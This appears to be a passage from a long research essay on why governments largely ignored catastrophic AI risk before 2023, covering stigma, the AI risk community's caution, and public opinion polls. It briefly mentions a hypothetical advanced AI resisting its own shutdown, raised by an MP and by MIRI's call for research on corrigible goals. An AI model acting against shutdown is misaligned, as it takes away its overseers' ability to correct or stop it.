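In 2021 a writer on an online forum asked why governments seemed so relaxed about companies that openly said they were building AGI. The writer reasoned that officials would react if a company announced it was building a private nuclear arsenal. Ignorance seemed a poor excuse by then, since Bostrom's book had been a bestseller and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had spoken about the danger.

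The post drew about 100 more comments on two larger websites. On one of them, Hacker News, which is popular with programmers, most commenters thought AGI was a pipe dream and nothing to worry about. Most people there write under pseudonyms, so they had little to lose by admitting to a fear of AI and probably meant what they said. They were not officials, but officials who consulted technical people would have met the same opinion.

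Another participant pointed out that governments were also calm about companies that planned to colonise Mars, replace national currencies or produce almost free energy from nuclear fusion. Officials may have treated AGI as one more extravagant promise from the technology industry. Someone else replied that after so many failures in fusion, perhaps nobody wanted to risk looking stupid by admitting they took it seriously. This is also a kind of stigma, though it comes from failed predictions rather than from films.

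Two accounts describe policymakers as unconvinced by concerns about AI, rather than convinced and afraid to say so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency to people who looked only at what it could do at the time, which made it hard to persuade most policymakers to do anything but leave it alone. He was describing the years since AI became a major commercial technology, but AI could do even less in 2018. Clark (2025) made a related point in *Import AI 410* about officials who were dealing with a war in Europe, trade disputes and terrorist plots. People who warned them that AI might kill everyone often didn't realise "how completely crazy they sound".

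The best evidence of a gap between private and public opinion concerns scientists. There was little sign in AAAI's sceptical letter to the White House in 2016 that the median researcher surveyed that year gave extinction, or something as bad, a 5% chance. The letter and the survey are compatible, though, since a person can doubt Bostrom's account and still allow some chance of disaster. A confidential survey of officials from those years would be much more useful, but there doesn't seem to be one.

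### Whether films helped or hurt

Science fiction films have sometimes moved leaders to act. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his most senior general whether anything like it could happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the answer led to a presidential directive on computer security the following year. Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, recalled in October 2023 that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's worries.

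Astronomers who wanted a search for dangerous asteroids complained about a "giggle factor" in Washington. NASA nevertheless committed to the search in 1998, the year Hollywood released both *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*. By then politicians had seen photographs of a comet's 1994 collision with Jupiter, which made the danger harder to laugh at.

Stigma and disbelief are hard to separate as causes. People laugh at a warning because they think it is false, and then few examine it closely enough to find out whether it is. Ridicule probably made officials slower to look at the arguments about AI, even if few people were secretly convinced by them.

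### The taboo after Bletchley

"The taboo is broken," wrote Chace, an author of books on AI, after Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. President Obama had discussed AGI with *Wired* in 2016 and Johnson had at least joked about terminators at the UN, so Chace's claim that no country's leader had broached existential risk from AI before that autumn is too strong. But the summit treated the subject seriously, and 28 governments signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though Chace noticed that they still avoided the word "existential".

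In a research paper published a week before the summit, the government said there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI. Yet experts in the Government Office for Science thought such a threat "highly unlikely", according to City A.M.'s *No10*. The paper was a chance for any secretly alarmed officials to say so. It is only one paper, and officials may still have been cautious about their reputations, but it reads more like the work of doubters who had agreed to consider the question.

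Others complained that politicians had fallen for a story. An article on ConservativeHome, a website for members of Britain's governing party, said that the summit had dropped real-world concerns in favour of "sci-fi narratives", and that the government should leave existential risk to philosophers. In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, Orlowski (2023) called the year's policy debate "a giant work of collaborative science fiction". He praised the 2021 strategy for concluding that AI was unlikely to harm anyone, though the strategy did not say that about AGI.

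Politicians still risked ridicule for raising the subject. In March 2023 Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member of the House of Commons science committee, asked three technology companies how anyone would stop a clever system that had an interest in surviving. Orlowski mocked her for speculating that a computer might decide to kill every cow on the planet.

Yet he thought the stigma now fell on sceptics. An unnamed Whitehall insider had told him that anyone who questioned the new alarm about AI could "kiss goodbye to a career" in Westminster. This is one anonymous remark, passed on by a columnist who agreed with it. If it is true, some of the officials who endorsed the government's new position on AI in 2023 were hiding their doubts, and their agreement is no better evidence of what officials privately thought than the silence of 2018.

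## The AI risk community's caution about governments

In 2016 few outsiders were demanding action, so officials who kept quiet for fear of ridicule had few people they could quote instead. When the White House asked the public for advice on AI that summer, the two institutes best known for worrying about superintelligence both advised against regulation.

Governments usually act on a problem when someone presses them to. Companies asked for light rules, and campaigners against bias asked for audits and bans. If the people most afraid of catastrophe asked only for research grants, a sympathetic official had little reason to offer more, and a sceptical one could point out that even the people most worried saw no need for a law. On this account, governments neglected catastrophic risk partly because the AI risk community chose not to press them.

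### What the two institutes asked for

Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, told the White House that accidents with sufficiently advanced systems "could pose serious risks to human society". But he called regulation on these grounds "extremely premature and undesirable", because current systems were far too weak to pose such a threat and might remain so for decades. He asked the government to fund technical safety research, including four topics he called "shovel ready", and its AI subcommittee to talk to groups that study long-term risks.

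Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared controlling an advanced AI system to writing a tax code. Legislators hope that people who follow their own interests under the code will produce good results, but people find loopholes. Soares feared that an AI system would find them much faster, without the goodwill and common sense that limit the damage people do. He asked for research on how to give systems goals that match what their operators intend, make systems pursue those goals reliably, and make them tolerate design mistakes, for example through a goal that gives a system no reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown.

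Soares also recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were very uncertain about AI's future and the technology could soon save lives. But he suggested that policymakers should eventually use incentives to make developers cooperate, perhaps in multinational projects, because developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety.

Other people who shared the concern were just as restrained. The Future of Life Institute asked for more research funding. Bostrom named two co-founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the experts who agreed with him, but DeepMind's own submission to the White House did not mention superintelligence. It dealt with privacy and bias, and asked the government to support a treaty against autonomous weapons. Bill Hibbard was an exception. He had asked for disclosure rules before the White House report came out in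 2016, and he urged them again afterward.

The White House's October report gave the institutes roughly what they had asked for, supporting long-term research without new rules for superintelligence. MIRI called its recommendations on AGI reasonable. Even Bostrom opposed regulation, and an official could truthfully have told a minister so.

### Why they held back

Many people in the community feared that governments would hear about the power of AGI and miss the danger. Warning a defence ministry that a machine could outthink a country also gives it a reason to want the machine first. Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of work on AI risk, raised this concern in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), where it explained one of its largest grants. It thought that American security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority", which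 does nothing to prevent accidents. The fear turned out to be reasonable, since a commission advising Congress proposed a race to AGI in 2024.

Early rules might also be bad and hard to remove. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy wrote in early 2023 that governments were "stickier" than companies, with a much harder time getting rid of rules that no longer made sense. He preferred them to keep their options open. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* raised a more basic doubt. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. The foundation used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show how much such a doubt matters:

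| Type of grant | No effect | Gain of 100 units | Loss of 100 units | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might fail | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units |
| Might fail or backfire | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units |

Both grants are equally likely to succeed, but the one that might backfire is worth half as much. If its chance of backfiring rose to 40%, it would be worth nothing. This ordinary cost-benefit reasoning favours research over lobbying, because a research paper that nobody reads does little harm.

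The community's career advice also encouraged restraint. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* advised people entering the field to spend their first few years learning how government works "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It also warned about the "unilateralist's curse", which affects groups whose members can each act alone. Suppose a public campaign would do harm, and ten people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A group that understands this will want its members to wait for broad agreement.

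The evidence that people feared a partisan fight is thin. It comes from a letter to the White House by Kyle Bogosian, a Tulane University student with no connection to either institute, who had attended the 2016 workshop on safety in Pittsburgh. He did not want the debate to become like the one over climate change, with "rampant polarization" and sensational news coverage. He asked people who worried about long-term safety not to try to cut AI funding or claim that AGI was imminent. He also recalled that Ed Felten and many others at the workshop feared that AI research would lose support because of alarming news stories. That fear gave worried researchers a reason to reassure officials, but one student's letter isn't enough to show that many of them thought this way.

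There is better evidence that the AI risk community had no worked-out proposals. In September 2017, Carrick Flynn wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that "entangled and under-defined research questions" were holding the field back. He advised people suited to practical policy work to get into useful positions and wait until researchers made progress on those questions.

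These questions were still unsettled in 2021. That year a grantmaker who had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field reported that they agreed very little about which ones would help. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress was safer, and he thought they might agree less than they had a few years earlier. Flynn's post now carries a note that he no longer endorses it.

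### Grants, careers and a security institute

The community put its money and people into research and preparation. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early review for donors, listed technical research, research on law and policy, and education as things to fund, but not lobbying. By then, Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to others.

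Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants it made between 2015 and 2020 at least partly to influence AI governance. It made five of them before 2017 and 17 in 2020. Many went to established security think tanks, such as the Center for a New American Security and RAND, and others paid for scholarships and career advice. In 2017 Miles Brundage wrote 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which covered the roles worth aiming for and how to get them.

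The largest policy project was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch it under Jason Matheny of NSCAI. Two more grants in 2021 added almost $47 million. Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* described CSET as a source of nonpartisan advice on the security implications of new technologies. CSET's staff planned to follow developments in other countries, brief officials and train people for policy jobs.

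The foundation hoped that better-informed officials would take accidents and arms races more seriously. But it also listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might draw attention to AI and so "lead to premature regulatory attention". It was relying on CSET to communicate carefully.

CSET's subject may also have strengthened the competitive framing that Open Philanthropy distrusted. A centre that studies foreign technology for security officials will produce a lot of work on China, whatever its founders think about accidents. CSET's work on chip supply chains was useful to anyone who wanted to limit China's access to chips. Officials could use this research without sharing the concerns of CSET's funder, though none of this shows that CSET caused the restrictions on chips.

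### Grace's challenge

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, questioned the community's restraint on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people who feared extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the option of actively slowing AI down. She objected that they were judging two projects by different standards of ambition, since they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it delusional to try to coordinate people.

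She collected the reasons she had heard for not trying:

- Slowing AI would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would win.
- Regulators didn't understand advanced AI, which did not yet exist, and would regulate it badly.
- Convincing AI professors of the danger was close to impossible, let alone the public.
- Researchers at AI companies were friends of the safety community, and their goodwill was valuable.

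Some motives were more personal, such as hoping to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, or not wanting to sound like a Luddite. The friendships also came with money and jobs. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, and Bostrom had told the White House that his group informally advised both OpenAI and DeepMind. People in that position might reasonably have thought cooperation was the best way to make AI safe, but they also had something to lose from a public fight.

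Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though most have not signed a treaty against it. She suggested that laboratories could agree in advance when to pause, that governments could limit the supply of computing power, and that people could tell the public that AI was becoming dangerous.

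She argued that slowing AI deserved serious thought, but did not claim to know it was right. She also warned that she had seen only part of a large community and that people in Washington might have had different conversations. But she wrote before governments took up catastrophic risk in 2023, so that change did not influence how she remembered events. Her post is good evidence that at least part of the community had avoided the subject.

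Some readers objected that a pause in AI research would not stop chips from improving. When research resumed, developers could use the accumulated computing power to make a sudden leap, leaving less time to react.

### MIRI's reversal and the defence of restraint

MIRI changed its position more sharply. In March 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of research, because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. Soares, who had advised the White House against broad regulation, wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky arguing for an international ban on building superintelligence.

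This doesn't prove the 2016 advice was wrong. Soares had asked for research into what needed doing, and by 2023 AI had advanced much faster than that research. But if MIRI's later view is right, governments lost seven years they could have spent preparing for a halt.

The best argument for the earlier restraint is that policymakers would not have listened. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts visits to Washington at which policymakers often assumed that companies had AI under control. Many people in industry expected regulation to solve the problem. One adviser told Soares and Yudkowsky in June 2025 that Congress generally did not seem to believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. If lawmakers doubted the companies in 2025, they would hardly have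 believed two small institutes in 2016.

Early pressure might also have used up goodwill that was more valuable later. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025), Whittlestone argued that political interest rises and falls, and that advocates should prepare proposals for when it rises. Her advice to prepare resembles what Open Philanthropy thought it was doing, though she was not defending the silence before 2023 and also wanted people to make the public case in the meantime.

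The foundation's model was the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. Two other foundations had funded a study of the danger as the Soviet Union fell apart. Ash Carter, who co-wrote it, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in November 1991, and within about a month they had built a consensus for a law. By 2013 the programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Experts working quietly can evidently be very effective when they have a plan ready. But Carter was describing weapons that everyone knew existed, in a country that was visibly collapsing. The AI risk community had no such crisis to point to, and its strategists admitted that they had no agreed plan.

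### How much the caution could explain

The community held back much more from proposing remedies than from describing the danger. By 2016 Bostrom's group had informally advised the British prime minister's office, an American intelligence research agency and the foreign ministries of Finland, Japan and Singapore, according to its submission to the White House. Some of its members later sent advice to the EU's HLEG. Musk, meanwhile, was publicly demanding regulation. Governments therefore had several chances to hear that AI might be catastrophic. The lack of pressure from the community can help explain why they had no proposals to consider, but not why most left the danger out of their strategies.

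The community was also too small to make governments address catastrophic risk. MIRI and FHI sent only a few of the 161 responses mentioned in the White House's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). FHI's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) describes an institute that had just grown by a third and was still reorganising. Even in 2021, the grantmaker who found so little consensus estimated that only a few thousand people in the world gave priority to the long-term future. By comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters, and they too rarely get the policies they want. CSET's first grant came to $11 million a year, while technology companies were spending about €100 million a year on lobbying in Brussels alone.

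More pressure in 2016 would probably have changed little. The main scientific societies had given the White House sceptical advice, and a demand for licences from Bostrom might have made his modest request for research money look less reasonable. The community's restraint is harder to defend after 2020, when language models were improving quickly and it had more money and better contacts. Britain, where FHI and several sympathetic groups were based, was the only major country to mention the risk of non-aligned AGI in its national strategy. If those groups had agreed on a specific, undemanding request, such as a duty to report large training runs, British ministers might have considered it in 2021.

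## Public opinion and the low priority of AI

In 2018, voters could put pressure on a government in a way that a few small institutes could not. Many of the politicians who approved national AI strategies had to win elections, but hardly any of their voters were asking them to do anything about AI, let alone about an AI catastrophe. Governments may have neglected the danger because nobody would have punished them for it.

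Rules for advanced AI would have imposed immediate costs on companies, which would have complained. If the rules had prevented a catastrophe, voters would not have known that they had anyone to thank. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra similarly reported in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians could expect even less credit for preventing an AI catastrophe, because floods and hurricanes happen every few years and an AI catastrophe had never happened.

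### Concern and salience

People can express concern about a danger when a survey asks about it without giving it much weight when they judge governments or vote. Someone may tell a pollster that she is very worried about antibiotic-resistant bacteria, forget about them until the next survey, and vote on the price of housing. The weight people give an issue is called its salience, and pollsters usually estimate it by asking people to name the country's most important problems without showing them a list. Large numbers of people told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity. Those answers measured concern, so they are compatible with AI having been a low priority for voters.

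### Polls about the danger

Stephen Hawking warned in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Pollsters soon asked Americans whether they agreed (YouGov, *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead to the end of the human race*). The Monmouth University Polling Institute asked a similar question in spring 2015 and repeated it eight years later (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2023).

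The British Science Association published a poll with more than 2,000 responses in March 2016, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity*. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase ...* (2023) traces another British question back to 2016, and the sample for its 2022 figure comes from YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022). Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most detailed survey of American attitudes in June 2018 and published it in January 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence*.

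| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, after Hawking's warning | Americans | Could AI lead to the end of humanity, as Hawking predicted? | 27% "probably would", 50% "probably would not" |
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, March–April 2015 | 1,005 Americans | How worried are you that AI machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 44% very or somewhat worried |
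| British Science Association, published March 2016 | More than 2,000 Britons | Does AI threaten humanity's long-term survival? | 36% believed it did |
| YouGov, 2016 | Britons | Which causes of human extinction are most likely? (choose up to three) | 5% chose robots or AI |
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | 2,000 Americans | What would be the impact of high-level machine intelligence? | 12% "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" |
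| YouGov, January 2022 | 1,747 Britons | Same as 2016 | 7% chose robots or AI |
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, January 2023 | 805 Americans | Same as 2015 | 55% very or somewhat worried |

The British Science Association's question is a paraphrase of its headline result. Robohub complained in *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) that the association had not linked to the full survey.

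The results range from 5% to 55% largely because the questions differ. People can say they are somewhat worried without comparing AI to other risks, but those who can choose only three causes of extinction have to weigh it against nuclear war and climate change. The two Monmouth polls are better evidence of a trend because they used identical wording. Sampling error would not easily explain the 11-point rise between them, even though the 2023 poll had a margin of 5.7 points.

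In 2015, 54% of Americans with a high school education or less were worried about AI, compared with 28% of college graduates. Most officials and their advisers have degrees, so their friends and colleagues were probably less worried than the public as a whole.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked each person to rate five of 15 global risks, defined as events that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans put AI among the less likely and less damaging risks. On average, according to the center's *Appendix C*, people gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance of occurring within ten years, level with synthetic biology at the bottom of the list. Natural disasters were rated most likely, at 69%. AI's average impact score was 2.29 out of 4, and only a failure to address climate change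 scored lower.

Taken literally, these percentages imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would strike within a decade, so their order is more informative than their values. Zhang and Dafoe thought the order could mean either that the average American did not see AI as a serious global risk, or that Americans did worry about advanced AI but expected the harm to come more than ten years later. The second reading has some support, because 21% expected high-level machine intelligence to be bad on balance, in addition to the 12% who feared something like extinction.

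But the median respondent also saw a 54% chance that such machines would arrive within ten years, much sooner than most AI researchers expected. People who believed that and thought the machines dangerous should have ranked AI higher. Perhaps they expected the harm to come some time after the machines arrived. It seems at least as likely that most had never thought about the subject long enough to make their answers consistent, as one would expect of an issue with high concern and low salience.

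### What people named without a prompt

Gallup regularly asks about 1,000 Americans an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The category closest to AI is the broader "advancement of computers/technology". Jones and Saad (2019), in *Gallup Poll Social Series*, reported seven polls between August 2018 and February 2019, when many governments were writing their AI strategies. In six of them, fewer than 0.5% of people named computers or technology, and in the other nobody did. In February 2019, the month of President Trump's executive order on American leadership in AI, 35% named the government and 19% named immigration.

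Little had changed just before ChatGPT's release. According to Gallup (2023), nobody in the September and October 2022 samples named computers or technology. The category had reached 1% in at least one month in late 2021, according to a copy of a Gallup table.

The question can miss concern about long-term dangers because it covers only problems facing the country today. Someone who expected an AI catastrophe in 2045 could sincerely have answered "inflation". Still, politicians could correctly conclude from these polls that AI would not decide many votes.

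### What low salience leaves unexplained

The public paid little attention to AI, so politicians could ignore it, but dozens of governments wrote AI strategies anyway. A summary of *Artificial Intelligence* observed that industry and governments dominated the policy conversation, and that the public's influence was still to come. If the public demanded no AI policy at all, that can explain why governments could safely leave out catastrophic risk, but not why they chose to write about competitiveness and ethics.

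People's answers to survey prompts only partly matched governments' priorities. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about 13 problems that AI might cause for large numbers of people in the country within ten years. Respondents rated surveillance, digital manipulation and data privacy the most likely, at 67% to 69%, which fits the prominence of privacy in government principles. But they thought hiring bias no more likely than a failure to align AI with human values, at 60% each, and put bias in criminal justice at 56%. The average importance scores for all 13 problems were also close together, from 2.47 to 2.62, so public opinion gave governments little reason to prioritize fairness over alignment.

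Competitiveness was not a popular cause either. Only 41% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents supported developing AI, while 22% opposed it and most of the rest were neutral. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 72% of Americans thought machines that could think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, so any politicians who tied AI to growth to appeal to voters would probably have struggled to persuade them.

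Politicians had little electoral reason to act on AI, but fear of voters was not stopping them, since voters would probably have accepted some regulation. In a 2022 online survey by MITRE and Harris, listed by AI Impacts, 82% of 2,050 respondents thought AI should be regulated. A Monmouth poll in January 2023 found that 55% favoured a federal agency for AI like the one that approves drugs, and 41% opposed it.

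The electoral explanation also fails for policymakers who didn't face competitive elections. China's leaders don't, and their priorities were much the same. Members of the House of Lords are unelected, yet their 2018 committee on AI also set superintelligence aside. The committee wrote that many public hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", in a passage quoted in *Scary Robots*. It treated public fear as an error to correct, as the Royal Society did later that year. Lord Willetts, who chaired the British Science Association, was more sympathetic in 2016. He wanted people to listen to the public's fears "as we go on to innovate and trail-blaze", though he assumed the innovation would continue.

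### Whether opinion led or followed in 2023

Research on media agenda-setting began with a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. They argued that news coverage has more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they think of them. On this theory, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the warnings that followed should have drawn more public attention to AI, and politicians might then have responded to their voters.

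Public concern about AI did rise, and some of the rise came before leaders took up the issue. Monmouth's January 2023 poll came two months before the open letter calling for a pause. Without data from the years between 2015 and 2023, though, the poll can't show whether ChatGPT caused the increase or concern had grown over several years. Following the news doesn't seem to have made much difference, because in both polls people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing.

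In Britain, the share of people who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose by only two points between 2016 and January 2022, to 7%. By early June 2023, just after leading researchers and executives had signed the statement on extinction risk, it had reached 17%. Far more people, 55%, chose nuclear war.

YouGov also asked whether the government should make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Support rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, so nearly half of the increase came before ChatGPT. The pandemic may have increased support for contingency plans of every kind.

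American polls from that spring are harder to compare. In April, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity And This Poll Proves It* reports that 61% of the 4,415 adults Reuters and Ipsos polled from 9 to 15 May saw a risk to humanity. It is easier to agree that AI poses a risk than to be concerned that it will end the human race, so the higher figure does not show that fear grew in a month. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that British attitudes to AI barely moved between May and the autumn. Far more people associated AI with jobs and society than with human survival.

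AI did not become a public priority early enough to explain what governments did in 2023. Leaders acted without any sign that votes depended on it. In Gallup's April 2023 poll, the equivalent of two people out of 1,013 named computers and technology as the country's most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2024) shows that nobody named them in October or November 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order on AI and Britain held the Bletchley summit.

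Governments may have been responding to the press rather than to a demand voters had already made. After the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that people "will be concerned by the reports" and that he wanted to reassure them. He apparently expected the headlines to cause worry.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines who led the debate about AI in Sweden. The researchers searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three of the researchers classified each piece by whether its core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, and most of the additional pieces were about short-term risks such as biased police software.

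Academics wrote 31 of the opinion pieces and politicians about a dozen. Eleven pieces argued mainly about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of those, but none of the academic computer scientists did, and neither did any politician. The result supports the researchers' expectation that academics rather than parties led the debate, but the sample is small, and opinion pieces can't show whether readers changed their minds.

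Bruinsma and colleagues also cite an older finding that Swedish voters followed their parties' views on computers and robots, not the other way round. If that pattern still holds, politicians who don't talk about an issue may help keep it unimportant to voters, and then treat the polls as a reason to stay silent.

### Salience in 2026

AI is now only slightly more salient than it was. In September 2026, 1% of Americans named computers or technology as the most important problem, up from below 0.5% from May to July, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In September, 30% named the government and 13% named inflation.

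British pollsters now have a category for AI, but few people name it as an important issue. In Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), 2% of 1,004 adults (about 20 people) mentioned "AI / Technology" among the important issues facing the country, and fewer than 0.5% put it first, while 41% mentioned immigration. AI was not among the 11 leading issues in Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026), the lowest of which scored 11%. Many more people worry about AI when asked about it directly. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that seven in ten people told King's College London they worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five thought it would lead to civil unrest.

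Governments can evidently act on issues that few voters mention. In the January Ipsos poll, 1% named nuclear weapons and fewer than 0.5% named pandemics, yet Britain spends money on both. Some of the 24% who named defence or foreign affairs may have had nuclear war in mind, however. Low salience is probably a bigger obstacle to expensive measures. A minister can open a testing institute without voters noticing, but would need to know that voters would accept the cost before halting the largest training runs. Most governments left catastrophic risk out of their national strategies, even though adding a paragraph about it would have cost almost nothing.

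## Where the explanations conflict, and the warnings leaders received

Each of these explanations fits the fact that most governments left catastrophic risk out of their strategies, but they differ on more specific questions. The table shows what one would expect to find if each were the main cause, with plain ignorance added for comparison.

| Main cause | Had leaders heard of the risk? | Did officials disbelieve it or keep quiet? | Who kept it out of documents? | What would change course? |
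|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | Neither | Nobody, as nobody raised it | A clear warning |
| Distant dates | Yes | Thought it could wait | The drafters | Signs that AGI was near |
| Sceptical scientists | Yes, with reassurance | Disbelieved | Scientific advisers | Eminent scientists changing their minds |
| Industry lobbying | Probably | Either | Company representatives | Companies wanting something else |
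| AI ethics community | Yes | Put present harms first | Ethicists and campaigners | That community losing influence |
| Remits | Perhaps | Either | Other departments, or nobody | An office with the duty |
| Evidence and tools | Yes | Saw nothing to act on | Officials checking the evidence | Tests, incidents or a workable rule |
| Fear of ridicule | Yes | Kept quiet | Nervous drafters | Respectable people speaking first |
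| Cautious AI risk community | Yes, but with no demand for rules | Either | Nobody, as nobody proposed rules | A campaign with proposals |
| Low salience | Perhaps | Either | Nobody needed to | Voters caring |

Most of the explanations are consistent with leaders having heard of the risk, so evidence that they had heard of it mainly rules out ignorance. Leaders' replies, and what the people warning them asked for, can also help show whether officials disbelieved the warnings, kept quiet or saw nothing they could do.

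### The workshop in Pittsburgh

In June 2016 the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop on keeping AI safe and under control. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced 17 technical experts for the public session on 28 June. Its main example was a self-driving car that has to get a human driver's attention and hand over control in a construction zone on a rainy night. William Scherlis, the organiser, saw "a window of opportunity" to build safety into engineering practice while the technology was young.

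The people most concerned with long-term risk spoke mainly at an exploratory technical session on 27 June, the day before the public session. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), they included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, then at Google. Ed Felten of the White House spoke at both sessions. Andy Grotto of the National Security Council and Jason Matheny, by then head of the intelligence agencies' research arm, spoke at the public one. No organisation devoted to existential risk had a speaker at the public session.

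One attendee who was worried about superintelligence took detailed notes. Mallah warned that even a slight mismatch between an AI system's values and human ones could end very badly, and nobody asked him about it in the panel that followed. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the elephant in the room, to some amusement. Amodei described the long-term dangers as extreme versions of ordinary accidents and thought it too early to work on them directly. In a panel on what governments should do, nobody would say that governments should regulate the design of AI systems, and the panellists preferred guidance and certification standards.

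Grotto, a national security official, spoke at the safety workshop about a different danger, that the public would turn against AI. He compared AI with genetically modified crops, which Europe had largely rejected after a public backlash, and warned against assuming that people would see the benefits of a new technology.

These are one person's notes, and the writer admitted picking out the parts about superintelligence, which made the subject look more prominent than it was. The notes suggest that officials heard a mild version of the warning, from people who mostly wanted research. The White House report that October supported research and set AGI aside, which was close to what the speakers had recommended.

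### Obama's answer

President Obama had heard the warning too. In August 2016 Joichi Ito and Scott Dadich, the editor of *WIRED*, interviewed him about AI and touched on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Obama said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", who were concerned about superintelligent machines.

Musk is the only source for what he asked Obama to do. Fortune (2023) reported his claim that he used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama to encourage AI regulation rather than to promote Tesla or SpaceX. The two dined in San Francisco in February 2015, though Fortune did not establish that this was the meeting. Musk had told a similar story before it could make him look prescient. In an interview quoted in TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018), he said he had warned Obama directly and tried for years to get AI regulated, but "nobody listened".

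Obama had listened to the warnings enough to explain why he wasn't acting on them. In the passage that MIRI quoted, he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence on the horizon. He mentioned estimates of three or five decades, "if ever", and expected "our kids, or our grandkids" to see it coming and figure it out. In other parts of the interview, which appear in Futurism's *Obama*, he said he thought his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted the team to worry about hostile groups breaking into computer systems. He thought government should have "a relatively light touch" and invest heavily in research. He also said most people were worrying about their jobs, not the singularity.

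"I think my directive ... is" sounds more like a president summing up his attitude than quoting an order, so the remark doesn't prove that he gave one. It is still the best evidence of what a head of government thought about the subject before 2023. He put the danger off because he thought it distant and doubtful, but he didn't mock it or show embarrassment about discussing it with a magazine. He was, however, months from leaving office and had little to lose.

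His reasoning has two weak points. Under the shorter estimate, AGI would arrive in about 2046, when his daughters would be in their forties and many officials then starting their careers would still be at work. Also, officials would see AGI coming only if somebody was measuring progress toward it. His administration recommended tracking milestones in October 2016, three months before it left office.

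### Musk and the governors

Musk gave his best-known warning to politicians on 15 July 2017, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada, interviewing him on stage, asked whether robots would take people's jobs. Musk answered that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

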